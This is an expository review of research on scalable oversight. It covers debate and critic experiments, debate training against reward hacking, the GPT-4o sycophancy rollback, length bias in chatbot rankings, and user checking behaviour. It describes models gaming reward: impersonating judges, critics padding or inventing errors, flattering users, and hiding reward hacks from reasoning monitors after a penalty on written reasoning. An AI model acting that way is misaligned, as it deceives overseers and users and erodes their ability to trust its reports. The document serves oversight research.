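*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic improved judgments of code and logic only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In two pairs of models where debate had no effect, judges did far less checking of their own once they had a critique to read. Where debate did help, a single critique provided most of the benefit. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest judges did 6.3% better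 on average when two models worked through their disagreement together than when they debated. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

People may benefit from debate more than AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. Roughly half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (P = 0.028), while a lone advisor left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

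This is modest support for debate. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, too few for the difference in final accuracy (57.6% versus 48.8%) to be significant (P ≈ 0.25). Results varied widely among the AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered a small Gemma model's from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. An exception is *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which found the result in its title. An earlier attempt at such training had produced no significant improvement. Developers also need to know whether debate training makes the model's own answers more accurate.

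### Training against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed unchanged throughout training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the model being trained could at first, but that model soon overtook it.

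In the simplest version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A third version rewarded right answers directly. In the other two, the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

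| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell | Fell steadily |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held up | Held up much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | Leveled off | No judge |

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the model was clearly hacking its reward. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. The model also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge was the same model throughout.

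Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with the truth by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. It can be written as:

MCC = (H − F) · √[p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a))]

H and F are again the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, p is the share of answers that are right, and a is the overall acceptance rate. In the invented example from the first section, with half the answers right, the persuasive display lowers MCC only from 0.30 to 0.28, while the informative display raises it to 0.46. MCC therefore mostly reflects discriminability in that example. But it also approaches zero if a judge accepts nearly everything, so MCC can fall even when discriminability doesn't.

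The tricks also seemed to carry over easily to new problems. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was smaller when rewards were based on the AI judge than when they were based on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn to exploit a judge on a few problems and then exploit it on many others.

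Adding the critic raised peak accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, or 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one, but training with the true answers was run only once. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that training with the critic (debate) had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent.

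The stability after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the peak. However, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of their training went into writing solutions. Slower training could by itself have delayed the reward hacking. A run with the judge alone at the same low rate would help show whether the stability came from debate or from slower training.

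Other changes to the game did not have the same benefit. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions sped up the reward hacking, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary experiments, using a critic that didn't train along with the solver was no better than using no critic.

### When the critic fools the judge

The critic could hack the judge too. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of critiques, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. The successful runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think such training will lead to judge hacking unless developers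 restrict the players. But a short critique may leave out the explanation a judge needs to understand a subtle error.

Even with the limit, the critic didn't become honest. Its usual instructions told it to confirm right solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded, because it got more reward when the judge rejected the solution. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that this is acceptable as long as the solver learns to give right answers, because developers will use only the solver's first answer and discard the debate. They still regard the critic's use of capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws as a limitation.

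Wells and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in concurrent work. Their solver became more accurate while their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. Kenton and colleagues, who discuss this work, attribute the difference in results mainly to the starting point. They say Wells and colleagues' model could already solve and judge most of its easier problems, so the researchers weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, so both the solver and the critic still had much to learn.

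This explanation is plausible but untested. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' own experiment also took over when it could write at length, so the word limits may matter as much as the difficulty of the problems.

A solver can improve even while a critic is misleading the judge, because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward. Suppose spurious critiques make the judge reject most solutions, so that it accepts 20% of right ones and 5% of wrong ones. Right answers still earn four times as much reward on average, so training still favors them. But if the critic gets the judge to reject every solution, right and wrong answers earn the same reward and the solver has nothing to learn from. That could explain why accuracy rose in one experiment and collapsed in the other's unrestricted runs.

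Giving the solver a chance to reply can help a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver quickly learned to fool the judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and a rebuttal from the solver slowed it further, bringing accuracy close to what the stronger judge achieved with a critic alone. The debates were poor, however. The critic invented quotations from the solution, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations.

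When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned during debate training to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. When they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them, but the solver's accuracy still improved. These are mild tests, since a model that follows an instruction to mislead may be easier to correct than one that has learned to mislead.

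A final experiment separated the critic's ability to find errors from its ability to convince the judge. When its reward was based on the true answers, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. In either case, a critic that can recognize a wrong answer may still struggle to persuade a weaker judge to reject it.

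## Observations from deployed systems and real training runs

The training experiments so far mostly used one kind of reward at a time and checked the results against an answer key or a fact-checker. Companies train their products on many rewards at once, change several things between versions, and often have no answer key for what users ask. Their experience can show that a failure seen in the lab also happens in a real product, but it is poor evidence of the cause, because two versions of a product rarely differ in only one respect. It also can't show how common the failure is, since outsiders hear mainly about cases that a company noticed and chose to publish.

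### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

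OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

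A small change in how rewards are weighted could change which answers training favors. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward but 2 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points lower overall. If they make up 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favor it. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

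Before OpenAI released the update, its offline tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

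The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up tends to do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. The expert testers used a different standard and noticed something wrong.

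The timing of user feedback may also have mattered. In its first explanation, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users can rate an answer seconds after reading it, long before they find out whether the advice was good.

User feedback was still of some use. After the release, OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and within two days could see that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI also considers a thumbs-down a fairly reliable sign that something went wrong.

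The episode is good evidence that a model can please trial users and pass its developer's tests while getting worse in a way the developer considers serious. It is weaker evidence that the new reward was responsible, because OpenAI didn't report results for the same update without that reward. OpenAI also didn't publish how much sycophancy increased or whether the model gave more wrong answers. Since the offline tests looked good, the model may have been as competent at mathematics and coding as before.

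OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release because of testers' impressions, even when user trials look good.

### Votes and style in chatbot rankings

Public rankings also show what users approve of. Chatbot Arena fits a statistical model to all its users' votes to give each chatbot a strength score. The model uses the same formula that turns reward scores into predicted preferences.

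To control for style, researchers add a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g·x))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, x is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and g is how strongly voters favor longer answers. The researchers can add similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

The method works because a chatbot's answers vary in length. In an invented example, chatbot A wins 60% of votes when its answer is one unit longer than B's, but only 45% when it is one unit shorter. The regression attributes the difference to length, which gives a g of 0.3, and estimates that A would win about 53% of votes if the answers were equally long. If A nearly always writes the longer answer, its unadjusted win rate will be close to 60%, so most of its apparent lead comes from length.

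When Chatbot Arena's researchers made this kind of adjustment in August 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini, two small models that had ranked alongside much larger ones, dropped in the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a much larger effect than formatting. These models are now old, so the example illustrates the bias in the votes better than it describes current chatbots.

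The adjustment doesn't fully separate style from substance. A longer answer may be better because it includes a necessary step, so controlling for length can remove some real quality along with the padding. The adjustment also misses anything the researchers didn't measure, such as flattery or a confident tone. Most of the questions have no answer key, so a drop in the adjusted ranking doesn't mean that a chatbot was wrong more often than its votes suggested.

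A ranking shows what training a model to win votes would reward, but not whether a developer trained its model that way. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on a reward built from Chatbot Arena votes, people accepted more of its wrong answers.

### A penalty on visible reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts, or reward hacking, directly affect the model's written reasoning, which people can read. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcuts, or by still taking them but not mentioning them.

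Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Hacking-related terms | Fell by 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that went unmentioned | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

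An overseer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, although the solutions suggested it had increased.

The 61% drop is in the use of certain terms, and the number of openly discussed hacks probably fell much less. If the signs of hacking in the solutions are proportional to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks then rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell from about 89 to 80, a drop of only 10%. Given the share of hacks that went unmentioned, a 61% drop in mentioned hacks would imply that total hacking fell by nearly half, which is hard to reconcile with the 26% rise in signs of hacking in the solutions.

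The run is close to a natural experiment because Google could compare it with a similar run that took place after Google had hidden the model's thoughts. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the comparison run. This makes it less likely that mentions become rarer just because training goes on, and supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

But Google didn't set up the two runs as an experiment, so they may have differed in other ways. One small run of each kind also can't show how much results vary. And the comparison covers only what the model mentioned, so it doesn't establish that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model got better at finding shortcuts.

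It is also unclear what the unmentioned hacks involved. The model may have described the same plans in more innocent words, which a more careful reader could still catch. Or it may have learned to take familiar shortcuts without writing out a plan, which would leave the reader little to find. Experiments on written reasoning have shown that models can leave out an influence on their answers even when nobody has trained them to hide it, so an increase in unmentioned hacks does not prove that the model intended to deceive.

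The effect of the penalty may also depend on how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini models are better at this than OpenAI's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best of all current models.

At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so reading its reasoning remained useful. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. The run wasn't part of Gemini 4 Argon's training, so it doesn't explain why Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

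### Approval, votes and reasoning compared

The three cases differ in what was under pressure and in whether anyone had a separate measure of the work.

| Case | What earned a better score | Separate measure of the work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users' approval, among other rewards | Offline tests, but none for sycophancy |
| Chatbot rankings | Users' votes | None for most questions |
| Google's training run | Reasoning that did not reveal shortcuts | Signs of hacking in the solutions |

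Google's run is the clearest example of a model's displayed reasoning changing separately from its behavior, because Google measured both. But Google didn't measure whether the cleaner reasoning made any overseer trust the model more. The GPT-4o trial and the rankings show what people liked but provide little evidence about whether the answers were right.

The cases also call for different remedies. A developer can't ignore what users think, so after the GPT-4o update OpenAI needed tests that didn't depend on users' approval. Rankings can be adjusted only for features that someone has thought to measure. With written reasoning, a developer can remove the pressure altogether by basing the reward only on the solution. That doesn't guarantee complete reasoning, but it removes one incentive to leave things out.

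### How users check answers in practice

A persuasive display would do less harm if users routinely checked answers. Biswas and Lin provide the best recent evidence on how often they do, using conversations from two collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that people agreed to make available. The most recent conversations are from October 2025, so the data don't cover the newest models.

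In 368,644 cases, about three quarters of the total, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users checked (for instance, by asking for a source) or challenged 28.7% of these answers. A language model classified the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its checking and challenging labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

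Answers often appealed to evidence without showing it. About 32% invoked research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.3% contained a written web address. The program that detected appeals to authority was correct about two thirds of the time, so the real ratio is probably nearer 16 to 1 than 24 to 1. Some chatbots may have shown links that the saved conversations didn't preserve.

The table shows how features of an answer were related to the user's next message. A value of 1.10 under "Checking" means the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher when the answer had that feature, after adjustment for topic, length, model and position in the conversation.

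| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Visible reasoning | 1.21 (uncertain) | 1.28 |
| Appeal to authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 (uncertain) | 1.08 |

The figures for web addresses come from a statistical model that adjusts for the platform instead of the exact version of the chatbot. The two values marked as uncertain are compatible with no relationship.

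These associations don't show that the features caused people to check. Someone who already doubts a chatbot may ask for a source, receive a link and keep asking questions. Links would then be associated with more checking even if they reassured people. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by deciding who saw links. Similarly, the lack of a clear relationship between confident wording and checking doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, who found that people reported fewer errors when the same reasoning was worded more confidently.

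What users do after an answer seems to depend more on the task than on the answer's wording, though neither predicts it well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features of the answer predicted the user's next move with a score of 0.55, while the topic, type of request and position in the conversation scored 0.59. In conversations about technical problems, users checked answers more often but challenged them less often when the wording was uncertain. Visible reasoning tended to go with challenges in ShareChat and with checks in WildChat.

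Scrutiny also varied widely between conversations. In the tenth of conversations where users were most skeptical, counting only those with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged at least 71% of answers. These conversations made up 14% of conversations about technical help but only 5% of those about writing, possibly because a wrong answer is easier to notice when it makes a program fail.

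Users challenged an answer 35% of the time after challenging the previous one, compared with 10% after accepting it. About three quarters of that gap remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, so most of it comes from some conversations being more contentious throughout rather than from one challenge leading to another.

None of this measures how much users trusted the answers. Questioning an answer is as ambiguous as moving on, because a user who asks "are you sure?" may doubt the answer but still trusts the chatbot enough to ask it for confirmation. The data also exclude people who stopped replying, whether they were satisfied or gave up.

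The researchers also didn't know which answers were right. A 28.7% rate of checking and challenging could mean that users caught most of the errors, or that they questioned good answers and accepted bad ones. Without that information, nobody can calculate d' or c for these users, or tell whether the features that accompanied more scrutiny also accompanied better judgment.
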